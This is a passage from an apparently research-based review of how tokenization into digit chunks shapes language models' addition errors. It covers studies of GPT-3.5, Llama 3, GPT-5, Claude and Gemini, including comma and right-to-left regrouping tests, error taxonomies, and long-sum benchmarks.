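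If carries are the cause, the errors should fall in the first two tokens of the answer and never in the last, since nothing carries into the units. Singh and Strouse report the wrong digit's position within its token but not which token it was in. They suggest that longer tokens might help a model handle longer numbers, because it would have to cross a token boundary only at every third digit.

They also tested whether GPT-3.5 was writing common tokens in place of rare ones, as Razeghi and colleagues' work on GPT-J might suggest. They had no access to the training text, so they estimated frequency from the order in which BPE had added the tokens to the vocabulary, since common strings tend to be added first. When GPT-3.5 made an error under L2R, the wrong token was more common than the right one in 56% of cases, against 50% by chance. For the fourth-digit errors, it picked the most common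 of the ten candidate tokens about 16% of the time, against 10% by chance. For the off-by-one errors, it picked the most common of three candidates (the right token and its two neighbours) 7 times out of 24 under R2L and 17 times out of 53 under L2R, close to the one in three expected by chance. Frequency may have influenced some of the guesses, but it can't explain why they all fall on the fourth digit.

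### Later versions and a repeat

Singh and Strouse ran the same sums on later versions of the models. The gap between L2R and R2L was just as large in two later versions of GPT-3.5. In GPT-4, the gap was clear in the March 2023 version, much smaller in the June version, and larger again in GPT-4 Turbo, released in November. Longer answers were still the main source of errors, although GPT-4 made fewer errors on them than GPT-3.5 did.

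Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming the effects of tokenization. This assumes that GPT-4 is larger than GPT-3.5 and that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4. Size also seems unlikely to explain the improvement between the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI presented as updates of one model. Singh and Strouse acknowledge that it is hard to draw conclusions without knowing what the updates changed.

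In July 2024 Max Buckley, a software engineer at Google, repeated the comma test in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*. He drew 300 pairs of numbers between one million and one billion for each model and again gave it eight solved examples.

| Model | Splitting of plain numbers, according to Buckley | Plain | With commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Pure BPE | 28.3% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | L2R chunks of three | 50.3% | 97% |
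| Llama 3 70B | L2R chunks of three | 68% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | L2R chunks of three | 90.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | L2R chunks of three | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | L2R chunks of three | 94% | 98.3% |

The GPT-3.5 score of 50.3% looks very different from the 75.6% in the original test, but the choice of sums can account for the difference. Nine out of ten numbers in Buckley's range have nine digits, and about 51% of his sums should gain a digit. In the original 90 sums, with ten for every combination of lengths, only about 23% should. Now apply the two success rates that GPT-3.5 had on the 1,300 sums, 8.25% with an extra digit and 93.8% without. The expected score is

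0.23 × 8.25% + 0.77 × 93.8% ≈ 74%

for the original test and

0.51 × 8.25% + 0.49 × 93.8% ≈ 50%

for Buckley's. Neither source makes this calculation, and Buckley may have used a later version of GPT-3.5. Still, it comes within two percentage points of both scores, so the extra digit is enough to explain most of what GPT-3.5 lost on plain numbers. It also means that a single accuracy figure for "addition" depends heavily on how the experimenter draws the numbers.

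Buckley also tested two models that he believed already used R2L chunks. Without commas, Claude 3 Haiku scored 99% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100%. To check the direction, he asked for a copy of "1000" and limited the number of tokens in the reply. He got back "1" with a limit of two tokens and "1000" with a limit of three, because one token went to something invisible in front of the number. An L2R tokenizer would have produced "100" first. This gives some support to the rumour about Claude that Hugging Face mentions, at least for Claude 3. The high scores are weaker evidence than the comma test, because Claude 3 differs from GPT-4o and Llama 3 in much more than its tokenizer.

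Even with commas, which line up the token boundaries, GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on longer numbers. Commas raised its accuracy on sums of 18- to 20-digit numbers from 35.3% to only 85%.

### Does a regular error point to an algorithm?

Singh and Strouse took the fourth-digit error as a sign that GPT-3.5 computes systematically rather than loosely matching a sum to similar ones in its training text. This is a reasonable inference. A model that recalled a similar sum and adjusted it would probably get the leading digits right and become less reliable towards the end, but GPT-3.5 could get a middle digit wrong and still get the later ones right. Loose matching should also favour common tokens, but the frequency check found only a slight preference for them.

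The fourth-digit error is less informative than a child's bug. A child with the smaller-from-larger bug will predictably answer 81 − 38 with 57. With GPT-3.5, we can predict which digit will be wrong but not what the model will write there, and its near-random choice of digit suggests that no faulty rule produces the error. The error therefore doesn't count as a bug by Brown and VanLehn's standard for children, which requires a bug to generate the actual wrong answers.

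The bigger difficulty is that the error disappears under R2L. The weights, digits and carries are all the same, so GPT-3.5's way of adding numbers can produce the right fourth digit. The error is therefore weak evidence about the addition procedure. It would appear if the model had one general procedure for adding pairs of chunks but could not pass a leftover digit to the next output token. It would also appear if the model had a bag of heuristics, with separate rules for each output token that it had learned mostly from sums where the answer lines up with the longer addend. Both models would get the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, and both would add well when the numbers are written with commas.

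Together, the two kinds of error suggest that GPT-3.5 computes on whole chunks of digits, though they don't show how it adds two chunks. If it added column by column, as a child does, and the tokens only delivered the digits, regrouping the digits should have left the errors in the same columns. Instead, one kind of error vanished and the other stayed at the ends of the tokens.

Even this conclusion depends on separators, which add tokens and forward passes as well as regrouping the digits. Singh and Strouse had no other way to regroup digits through OpenAI's interface. With an open model such as Llama 3, an experimenter can enter tokens directly and regroup the digits without adding anything to the text.

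## Llama 3 with its digits regrouped

Meta's Llama 3 is an open model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. Experimenters who do this also control the tokenizer, and can regroup the digits without adding commas to the text.

### Same text, different tokens

A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. Llama 3 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, so it could receive 42069 as 420|69, 42|069 or 4|2|0|6|9, but in training it received only the first.

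Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, recommend retokenization as an unusually clean test because it preserves every character of the prompt and uses only tokens already in the model's vocabulary. They contrast it with adding typos, which can also move token boundaries but change the words too, so either effect could explain a change in the model's answer.

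The test works only if the vocabulary allows more than one way to split a number, so it cannot be run on a model that has only single-digit tokens for numbers. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports a similar limit for Armenian, where the tokenizer of the open model Qwen3 allows only one split for many sentences.

Llama 3's tokenizer first cuts text into pieces using a pre-tokenization rule, then uses BPE to merge characters within each piece but never across pieces. For digits, the rule uses the pattern `\p{N}{1,3}`, which matches one to three digits. It starts from the left and takes as many digits as it can, so 42069 becomes 420 and 69.

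Hugging Face placed another rule in front of this one:

`\d{1,3}(?=(\d{3})*\b)`

The first part again matches one to three digits. The rest is a condition on what follows the match, which must be some number of complete groups of three digits (possibly none) and then the end of the number. For 42069, the tokenizer goes through these steps:

1. It tries 420. The remaining digits, 69, are not a complete group, so it rejects the match.
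2. It tries 42. The remaining digits, 069, are exactly one group, so it cuts after 42.
3. It tries 069. No digits remain, so it accepts the match.
4. The original rule receives 42 and 069. Both are short enough to leave whole, and each becomes one token.

A number with d digits takes d/3 tokens, rounded up, whether its digits are grouped from the left (L2R) or from the right (R2L). So unlike adding commas, switching to R2L doesn't add tokens to the question, and an answer in R2L groups takes no more forward passes than one in L2R groups.

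The rule applies only to the model's input. Llama 3 still generates its own output tokens, so it could answer an R2L question in its usual L2R groups.

### Ten-digit numbers

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, grouping the digits both L2R and R2L. The prompt told the model to reply with only the result, so it could not write out any working. It got 36.5% right with L2R groups and 70.2% with R2L groups. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

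One of their problems was 8492079913 + 4877278482. Under L2R, the sum and its answer read

849|207|991|3 + 487|727|848|2 = 133|693|583|95,

and under R2L they read

8|492|079|913 + 4|877|278|482 = 13|369|358|395.

The L2R version has the same kind of boundary mismatch as the sums that GPT-3.5 failed, and the R2L version has none.

Zheng and colleagues do not give separate results for addition and subtraction, but a rough calculation shows how much boundary mismatches could explain. Suppose that half the problems were additions and that the numbers were random. About 60% of the additions would have an answer with an extra digit, and about 21% of the subtractions would have an answer with fewer than ten digits. Altogether, about 41% of the problems would have a boundary mismatch under L2R. If the model failed all of those and got 70.2% of the others right, its score would be

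0.59 × 70.2% ≈ 41%.

The actual score was 36.5%, so mismatches could account for most of the loss.

With nine-digit numbers, regrouping would not have changed the questions at all.

### A gain that depends on length

Hugging Face had earlier tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on numbers of various lengths, with a few solved examples in each prompt. Regrouping raised average accuracy on addition from 0.699 to 0.791. After a few R2L examples, the model also wrote its answers in R2L groups, although it had been trained only on L2R groups.

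The post separates out "carry" additions, which it defines as sums whose answer takes more tokens than either addend, such as 999 + 111 = 1110. But it reports carry additions at every length, and the sum of two four-digit numbers never takes an extra token, so the category must actually be sums whose answer has more digits than either addend.

On these sums, the difference between the two groupings followed a cycle that repeated every three digits. The table shows how addends of six, seven and eight digits are split into tokens, with one length for each point in the cycle.

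| Digits in each addend | L2R: digits per token in addend → answer | R2L: digits per token in addend → answer | Better grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3, 3 → 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3 → 1, 3, 3 | L2R, slightly |
| 7 | 3, 3, 1 → 3, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 3 → 2, 3, 3 | R2L |
| 8 | 3, 3, 2 → 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 → 3, 3, 3 | R2L, by a wider margin |

The cycle is good evidence that the chunks affect accuracy, because a leading carry is the same operation at every length.

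The eight-digit case is the most informative. R2L has its largest advantage here, even though the answer has nine digits and so splits into the same tokens under both groupings. Only the question's tokens differ, so the gain at this length must come from the new split of the question (and of the questions in the solved examples), which lines up with the answer's tokens.

With six-digit addends, by contrast, the question's tokens are the same under both groupings and only the answer's tokens differ. L2R has a boundary mismatch and R2L does not, but L2R does slightly better. So we can't predict which grouping will do better from a mismatch alone.

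Unfamiliarity may be the reason. An R2L answer to such a sum starts with a lone 1 followed directly by a three-digit token, a sequence that Llama 3's tokenizer never produces. GPT-3.5 did well with a lone leading digit when a comma followed it, but that format is familiar because people often write numbers like 1,110.

Hugging Face found no significant difference for subtraction, multiplication or division. This makes some sense for subtraction, where random numbers of equal length produce a boundary mismatch about a third as often as in addition. In multiplication, each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits, so lining up the tokens should help less.

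The subtraction result is harder to reconcile with the large gain that Zheng and colleagues found. If half of their problems were subtractions and accuracy on those stayed the same, accuracy on the additions must have risen by about 67 percentage points, which is possible but very large. Llama 3.1 may also have improved on subtraction, or the test may have contained more additions than subtractions.

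### What the model could already do

Llama 3.1 failed 635 of the 1,000 problems with L2R groups and 298 with R2L groups. It therefore solved at least 337 of its 635 L2R failures, more than half, when the digits were regrouped. Its weights had not changed, so it could already produce those answers. A researcher who took the L2R failures as the limit of the model's arithmetic procedure would have been wrong about most of them.

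The R2L score may also be below the best Llama 3 can do. Some of the remaining 298 failures could come from the unfamiliar split, and others from carries between chunks.

An unusual split can also turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck. When Jain and colleagues gave the open model OLMo-2 7B programming tasks in many random splits, it solved some tasks that it never solved in repeated attempts with the usual split. But random splits made it fail more often on average. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that Llama 3.1 kept only 87.7% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks when they split the prompts at random. Changing the split does not normally help, so the large gain on arithmetic must come from something particular to R2L groups.

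Hugging Face argues that the model can't merely be repeating patterns from its training data, since it added better with digit groups it had never seen. This result rules out recall of whole token sequences but not a bag of heuristics, because a rule the model had learned for adding 492 and 877 in one position might also work when those tokens appear in another.

Neither test settles whether errors move with the token boundaries, because both scored only whole answers. An experimenter would have to record which digits were wrong under each grouping to find out.

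### Why a drop is harder to interpret

A new split may help or hurt in itself, and it is also unfamiliar to the model. If the two effects simply add up, the change in accuracy is

Δ = s − u,

where s is the effect of the split itself and u is the cost of unfamiliarity, which is zero or more. When accuracy rises, s must be positive and at least as large as the rise. When accuracy falls, s could be negative, zero or even positive.

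For Llama 3.1 on ten-digit numbers, Δ was 33.7 percentage points, so by this reasoning R2L groups improved its performance by at least that much.

Hugging Face also tried giving Llama 3 single digits, and accuracy collapsed once the numbers had more than a few digits. It attributes this to single digits being much further from the training data than R2L groups are. This is plausible, because the models Hugging Face trained on single digits from the start were its best at arithmetic. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that single digits are a bad way to split numbers.

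Zheng and colleagues' results on ordinary benchmarks fit this explanation. The more tokens a new split used, the more performance fell. Splitting a ten-digit number into single digits raises its token count from four to ten, while R2L grouping keeps it at four. But single-character tokens helped Llama 3.1 on some tasks, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5% and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%.

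A model could also fail on an unfamiliar split before it starts the arithmetic. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions in English with every character as its own token. The models partly rebuilt their usual tokens in their internal activations. Removing the rebuilt tokens from the early layers made the models get many more questions wrong.

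If Llama 3 treats digits as these models treat letters, it has to rebuild 347 from 3|4|7 before adding it to another number. A mistake in rebuilding the number would look like a mistake in addition. This is a guess, because the experiments used words rather than numbers.

The loss from using single characters also varies a lot between models. On four sets of questions, Yang and colleagues measured losses of 31 to 36 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4 to 8 for the larger Gemma 2 9B. We therefore can't measure u on one model and subtract it from the results of another.

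Base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, handle unfamiliar splits especially badly. When Zheng and colleagues split prompts into single characters, the base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 produced near-gibberish with spellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin", while the instruction-trained versions replied in fluent English.

Asked to repeat a word that arrived in single characters, the Llama 3.1 base model succeeded 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the instruction-trained version (92.0%), so the base models had not simply failed to recognise the words. But neither version could reliably tell an oddly split word from a misspelled one. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the instruction-trained version 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

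Zheng and colleagues suggest that both versions treat the unusual split as bad spelling. The base model continues in the same style, while the instruction-trained model has learned to answer properly however the user writes. Given a retokenized sum, a base model might likewise imitate the apparent errors and write wrong digits, even though it had recognised the numbers and could add them.

### Comparing one model with another

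Commas did not help every model in Reddy and colleagues' study of number scripts and formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly in every format with separators. It was also the only one of the four large models to receive each digit as its own token, so the tokenizer may be the cause, though this is unconfirmed.

Gemini already reads each digit as a separate token, so commas can't regroup them. It receives 922,436 as 9|2|2|,|4|3|6, the plain number with one token added. This explains why commas would not help Gemini, but not why they would hurt it. Reddy and colleagues say that single-digit tokens can't fully account for the low scores, though they consider tokenization an important factor.

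Their own results give a reason to doubt even that. Qwen3 4B also receives every digit separately, yet it was the most accurate of the small models they compared on these formats, and its best results were comparable to the large models'.

Even without Qwen3, the comparison could not isolate the tokenizer's effect. Gemini and GPT-4o come from different companies, and they may differ in size, training data and fine-tuning as well as in how they split numbers. With only one large model that splits numbers into single digits, anything else peculiar to Gemini would explain the results equally well. Some of Gemini's errors were also not arithmetical, because it often gave the right number in the wrong format when the models had to match the question's format. Two solved examples almost eliminated these errors.

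Reddy and colleagues ran a regression on their results, giving each model its own baseline to allow for differences in general ability. In this regression, each additional token per digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.60. But each model kept its own tokenizer, so its number of tokens per digit could change only when the text changed. The regression therefore compares different texts, whereas the tests on Llama 3 compare different splits of the same text.

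## Hundred-digit sums in the frontier models of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 or Claude, so outside researchers can't feed these models regrouped tokens as they can with Llama 3, but they can vary the length of the numbers. When digits are grouped in threes, a 99-digit number fills 33 tokens, while a 100-digit number leaves one digit in a token of its own. If tokenization affects the errors, their pattern may repeat each time the numbers grow by three digits. Bie and colleagues published results showing such a cycle in February 2026.

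### The test

For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers of that length and asked each model "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Each model answered 10,000 sums. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B. Other prompts did not significantly improve accuracy.

The grading was lenient. Bie and colleagues removed any commas, picked out the run of digits closest to the correct answer and compared the two. A reply that contained both a right and a wrong answer counted as right.

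Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. (In July 2024, Buckley had measured 89.7% accuracy for GPT-4o on 18- to 20-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt.) Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually added the numbers with a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

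### Two kinds of error

Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by comparing them with two ways in which column addition can fail. In a misalignment error, the answer fits adding the two numbers with one of them shifted. For a shift of s digits, the shifted sum is

A × 10^max(0, s) + B × 10^max(0, −s).

A positive shift s appends s zeros to A, which has the same effect as moving B s places to the right. An answer counts as misaligned if its first six digits match the shifted sum for some shift of up to ten digits in either direction, unless the answer is A or B itself.

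In a close carry error, the model gets the carry out of a column wrong when that column totals 9 or 10, including any carry in. To find these errors, Bie and colleagues read the answer from the left, stop at the first wrong digit and look at the column to its right. They count the error as a close carry if the digit is one too high and that column totals 9, or one too low and that column totals 10.

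In 555555 + 123456 = 679011, the column totals from right to left, including incoming carries, are 11, 11, 10, 9, 7 and 6. The hundreds and thousands are close carries because their totals are exactly 10, the minimum needed to carry, and one below it.

| Answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 680011 | Close carry error | The thousands total 9, but the model carried |
| 678011 | Close carry error | The hundreds total 10, but the model did not carry |
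| 5679006 | Misalignment error, s = 1 | 5555550 + 123456 |
| 1790115 | Misalignment error, s = −1 | 555555 + 1234560 |
| 55678956 | Misalignment error, s = 2 | 55555500 + 123456 |
| 679111 | Neither | The hundreds digit is one too high, but the tens total 11 |

Random mistakes would rarely look like shifted sums or close carries. Bie and colleagues put the chance that a random answer matches a shifted sum at about 0.002%. In a long random sum, about 9.5% of columns total 9 and another 9.5% total 10. If the first wrong digit were equally likely to be any of the nine wrong ones, only about 2% of errors would count as close carries. Even if a model added or dropped carries in random columns, only about 19% of its errors would count. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carry errors, so its mistakes do cluster in columns that total 9 or 10.

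Together, the two types covered over half of every model's errors.

| Model | Number tokens | Errors covered by the two types | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to three digits | 87.9% | 3 digits |
| GPT-4o | Up to three digits | 77.5% | 3 digits |
| GPT-5 | Up to three digits | 62.9% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single digits | 92.4% | 1 digit |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single digits | 60.4% | 1 digit |
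| Gemma 3 27B | Single digits | 55.6% | 1 digit |

Misalignment was the more common error type for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the models, 8,081 wrong answers fitted only misalignment, 9,347 fitted only a close carry and 543 fitted both. The errors outside these two types included "runaway" answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, some thousands of digits long.

The misalignment test probably misses some shifts, because it requires the first six digits to match and so finds only answers that were shifted from the start. If a model began misaligning digits at the fortieth, its first 39 digits would be right and its error would usually fit neither type. Some of the 37.1% of GPT-5's errors that neither type covers could be later shifts like this.

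### A cycle of three lengths

GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, especially when the numbers were long. With only 100 sums at each length, the measured accuracy at any one length is imprecise. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. Bie and colleagues therefore drew separate curves for lengths that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by three. The curve for multiples of three was clearly higher than the other two.

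To look for the same cycle in the other models, they applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a series repeats at each possible interval. If r(d) is the misalignment rate at length d, the transform at frequency f is

X(f) = Σ r(d) e^(−2πifd),

where the sum runs over the lengths. The exponential is a wave that repeats every 1/f lengths. When the error rate rises and falls in step with the wave, the terms add up and X(f) is large. Otherwise they mostly cancel.

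At f = 1/3, the wave takes only three values, one for each remainder on division by three. These values add to zero, so X(1/3) is zero if the three groups of lengths have equal total error rates. Suppose a model misaligned 10% of sums at multiples of three and 20% at all other lengths. Over lengths 1 to 99, the error rates in the three groups would total 3.3, 6.6 and 6.6, and the size of X(1/3) would be 6.6 − 3.3 = 3.3.

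GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all had a peak at a frequency of 1/3. The two Gemini models and Gemma had none.

Bie and colleagues scaled every model's spectrum to the same overall size, so a peak's height shows how strong the cycle is compared with the other variation in that model's error rate, not how many errors the cycle accounts for. The height also doesn't show which lengths had fewer errors. The accuracy curves show this for GPT-5, but it can't be determined from the spectrum alone for GPT-4o and Claude.

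The size of the shifts is separate evidence that tokens matter. A three-digit shift in GPT-4o and a one-digit shift in Gemini are both shifts of one token. For example, GPT-4o receives the sum of 123456789 and 111222333 as

123|456|789 + 111|222|333.

A three-digit shift gives 123|568|011|333. The model has paired each token of B with the wrong token of A, so the first output token is a copy of A's first token, and the second is the sum of A's second token and B's first (456 + 111, plus a carry). Except in GPT-5, the shifts nearly always went in this direction. Bie and colleagues suggest this may be because people usually write the longer number first.

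### Other explanations for the cycle

Bie and colleagues did not retokenize any numbers, so their evidence is a correlation between length and errors and a comparison of models. The comparison confounds tokenization with company, because the three models with single-digit tokens all come from Google and the three with longer tokens come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's models could share some other feature that makes one-digit shifts more likely. But it is hard to think of a difference between companies that would produce a cycle of exactly three lengths.

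Commas every three digits in ordinary text could produce a three-digit cycle if models had learned from them to handle numbers in groups of three. But Google's models show no such cycle, even though they must also have seen many numbers with commas.

Another candidate is the extra digit that made GPT-3.5 fail when an answer was longer than both addends. To find how often this happens, divide both numbers by 10^(d−1), so that each is spread evenly between 1 and 10. The possible pairs fill a square of area 9 × 9 = 81. The pairs that add to less than 10 fill a triangle of area 8 × 8 / 2 = 32. The share of sums that gain a digit is therefore

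1 − 32/81 ≈ 60%.

The share of sums with more digits than the numbers being added is about the same at every length, though slightly lower for one-digit numbers. These longer answers are no rarer when the numbers' length is a multiple of three, so they can't by themselves explain why GPT-5 does better at those lengths.

Bie and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mixture of token lengths. When the number of digits in each addend is a multiple of three, every token holds three digits. Otherwise GPT-5 also receives a shorter token at the end of each addend.

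The answer can contain short tokens too. It has only full tokens about 40% of the time when the addends have 99 digits (when the sum does not gain a digit), about 60% of the time when they have 98 (when it does gain one), and never when they have 100. GPT-5 does best at lengths such as 99. This suggests that the main problem is short tokens in the question, because if it were short tokens in the answer, GPT-5 should do best at lengths such as 98.

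This reasoning applies only if GPT-5 wrote its answers without commas, because commas split a number into right-to-left (R2L) groups whatever its length. Bie and colleagues removed commas before grading and do not report how often they appeared. GPT-5 can also write out hidden working before it answers, and it may regroup the digits there.

Even if the question's tokens cause the cycle, they could do so in two ways. Short tokens may be hard to handle in themselves, or the model may do better when token boundaries fall where the commas would, which under left-to-right (L2R) chunking happens only when the number of digits is a multiple of three. Both explanations predict the same cycle for GPT-5.

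Regrouping the digits from the right would help show whether the problem is short tokens or the position of the token boundaries. A 100-digit number would still have a one-digit token, now at the front, but the boundaries would match the commas. Accuracy should rise to about the level for 99 digits if the boundaries are the problem, but regrouping should not help much at this length if short tokens are. Llama 3 did better with R2L groups on seven- and eight-digit addends, which supports the boundary explanation for that model, but those sums were far shorter.

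Single-digit tokens avoid both problems, yet the models that use them tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, and that mixing token lengths weakens the benefit. This is plausible, because a 100-digit number takes 100 tokens in Gemini 2.5 and only 34 in GPT-5, so Gemini has more places where it could misalign digits. We therefore can't assume that single-digit models are a baseline free of tokenization effects, even though their errors have no three-length cycle.

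### Which way Claude splits numbers

If Claude splits numbers from the right, it would be a useful test of the two explanations. Its token boundaries would match the commas at every length, and only the presence of a short token would vary, repeating every three digits as numbers get longer. The same cycle in its errors would therefore point to short tokens as the cause.

Bie and colleagues' token counts for Claude Opus 4.1 are consistent with chunking in either direction. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports more detailed counts, made in September 2026, for the first digit of a number, the first two digits, and so on up to 40, in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits and at every third digit after that. L2R chunks would produce this pattern, as would R2L chunks that the tokenizer regroups each time the number grows.

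Output is more revealing because a limit on its length can cut a number off between tokens. In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, Rando and Tramèr asked Claude 3 to repeat "asdfasdfasdf" with a limit of one token and then two. It returned "as" and then "asdf", matching the pieces in which Anthropic's interface had streamed the text. Buckley's copying test, which pointed to R2L chunks, used the same kind of limit.

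That test used Claude 3, released in 2024, but token counts suggest that Opus 4.1 uses the same tokenizer. *ctok*, an unofficial program that reproduces Claude's token counts, treats the models from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 as one family. It predicted the exact count for all but one of the roughly 962,000 texts, in 350 languages, that its developer used to build it. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* shows a large change only after Opus 4.6, with the same text taking 5,039 tokens in Opus 4.6 and 7,335 in Opus 4.7.

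But these counts would match even if Anthropic had reversed the direction of chunking, so they can't prove it stayed the same. Published reconstructions also differ on the direction. *ctok* splits 12345 into 12|345, though according to its documentation its splits may not be Claude's own. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives Claude the same digit groups as GPT-4o, which are L2R.

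Of these tests, only Buckley's observed where Claude split a number, so Opus 4.1 probably uses R2L chunks. If it does, the cycle in its misalignment errors can't come from boundaries that move with the number's length, and short tokens are the more likely cause. Moving boundaries could still be an additional cause in GPT-5.

### Carry errors as coin flips

Close carry errors are less clearly connected to tokenization. Gemma 3 makes them with single-digit tokens, so they do not require three-digit chunks. In the chunked models, tokenization could still affect where they occur, as it did in GPT-3.5, whose off-by-one errors fell almost entirely on the last digit of a token. Bie and colleagues do not report where within a token the wrong digits fell, but this could be checked from their data. If tokenization has no effect, the errors should be spread about evenly over the three positions.

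They propose a simple statistical model of these errors. The language model writes its answer from left to right and makes no mistakes except at close carries. At each close carry it errs with the same probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. Its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is then

(1 − p)^n,

and the chance that its first error comes after exactly i correct close carries is p(1 − p)^i.

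About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If the error rate per close carry, p, is 2%, the accuracy on such sums is 0.98^15, or about 74%. At 100 digits, with about 20 close carries, it falls to about 67%. A language model that gets only half of the 75-digit sums right would have p ≈ 4.5%, so it would still handle more than 95% of close carries correctly.

Bie and colleagues tested the model on the sums with exactly 15 close carries, excluding any with other kinds of error. For each language model, they chose p to match the share of wrong answers, then compared the position of the first error with the prediction. The prediction fitted Gemma 3 27B well. Several other language models made fewer errors at the last close carry than predicted, probably because they are generally more accurate on the lowest digits.

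Because p was chosen to match the overall accuracy, that match is not evidence for the statistical model. Only the positions of the errors test the model. Every sum had 15 close carries, so this test does not show whether accuracy falls as (1 − p)^n when n changes.

A good fit would not show that the errors are random either. Suppose a model always gets a carry wrong when a certain pattern of digits follows it, and 2% of close carries in random sums have this pattern. Its accuracy on sums with 15 close carries would again be about 74%, and its first errors would be spread in much the same way. The model would have a bug in Brown and VanLehn's sense, but its errors would look random because the sums are random. One possible bug of this kind is limited lookahead, a failure to anticipate carries from further right that Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann describe in *The Lookahead Limitation*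 (2025).

Asking a model for the same sum several times, with some randomness in the output, would help to distinguish random errors from a bug. Random errors should occur at different carries each time, while a bug should cause errors at the same ones.

An intermediate case is also possible. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of sums with three addends, attributes most errors to wrong carries rather than wrongly added columns, and finds them concentrated near the point where the carry changes. If language models only estimate the carry, p would depend on how near each close carry is to that point.

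Tests on random sums can miss a bug. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent write an addition procedure into two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, by adding attention heads and neurons. In November 2026 he reported that all ten modified models got every one of 3,000 random sums right, at lengths of up to 30 digits. But the agent's reports on the ten models state that a run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9 can make them fail. A run of five starts at a given column in about one random sum in 100,000.

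Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, and the original 1.5-billion-parameter model got at most 2% of sums right when adding numbers with 17 or more digits. The modified models used the same tokens, so single-digit tokens did not make the failure unavoidable.

### Long sums in late 2026

The best models of late 2026 are much better at hundred-digit sums. On 31 October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models with 20 sums at each of five lengths. The models in the table could write out their reasoning but had no tools, and each reply was limited to 32,768 tokens.

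| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A model that got 14% of 100-digit sums wrong would still have about a 5% chance of scoring 20 out of 20, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model never fails. The improvement since 2025 may come partly from the written reasoning, because Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer.

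Many of the failures at 1,000 digits were not arithmetic errors. Gemini 4 Argon failed 11 of these sums, and in eight of them it ran out of tokens before finishing. Tokenization could affect how soon a model reaches the token limit. If Gemini 4 still splits numbers into single digits, as Gemini 2.5 did, each copy of a 1,000-digit number takes 1,000 tokens, compared with 334 for a model that uses chunks of three. Gemini 4 could then write out such a number about 32 times within the limit, and the other model 98 times.

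GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished all their replies well within the limit, and their wrong answers differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit could come from a carry error, and hundreds could come from a shift that began partway through the number. Mohsenvand did not sort the errors into types, and there were too few errors across the five lengths to show whether the three-length cycle remains.

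## Cascading carries in Mistral, Gemma and Llama 3

Language models write the highest digits of an answer first, so they have to predict carries. The next column is usually enough to determine whether a carry is coming. When two numbers are added, it isn't enough if its digits sum to 9, because a carry from further right will pass through it and change the digit on its left (a cascading carry).

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that language models look only one column ahead. This would be a limit of the computation itself, and they argue that it applies "regardless of tokenization" and model size. The February 2025 preprint and the November conference version cover partly different models.

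### The one-digit rule

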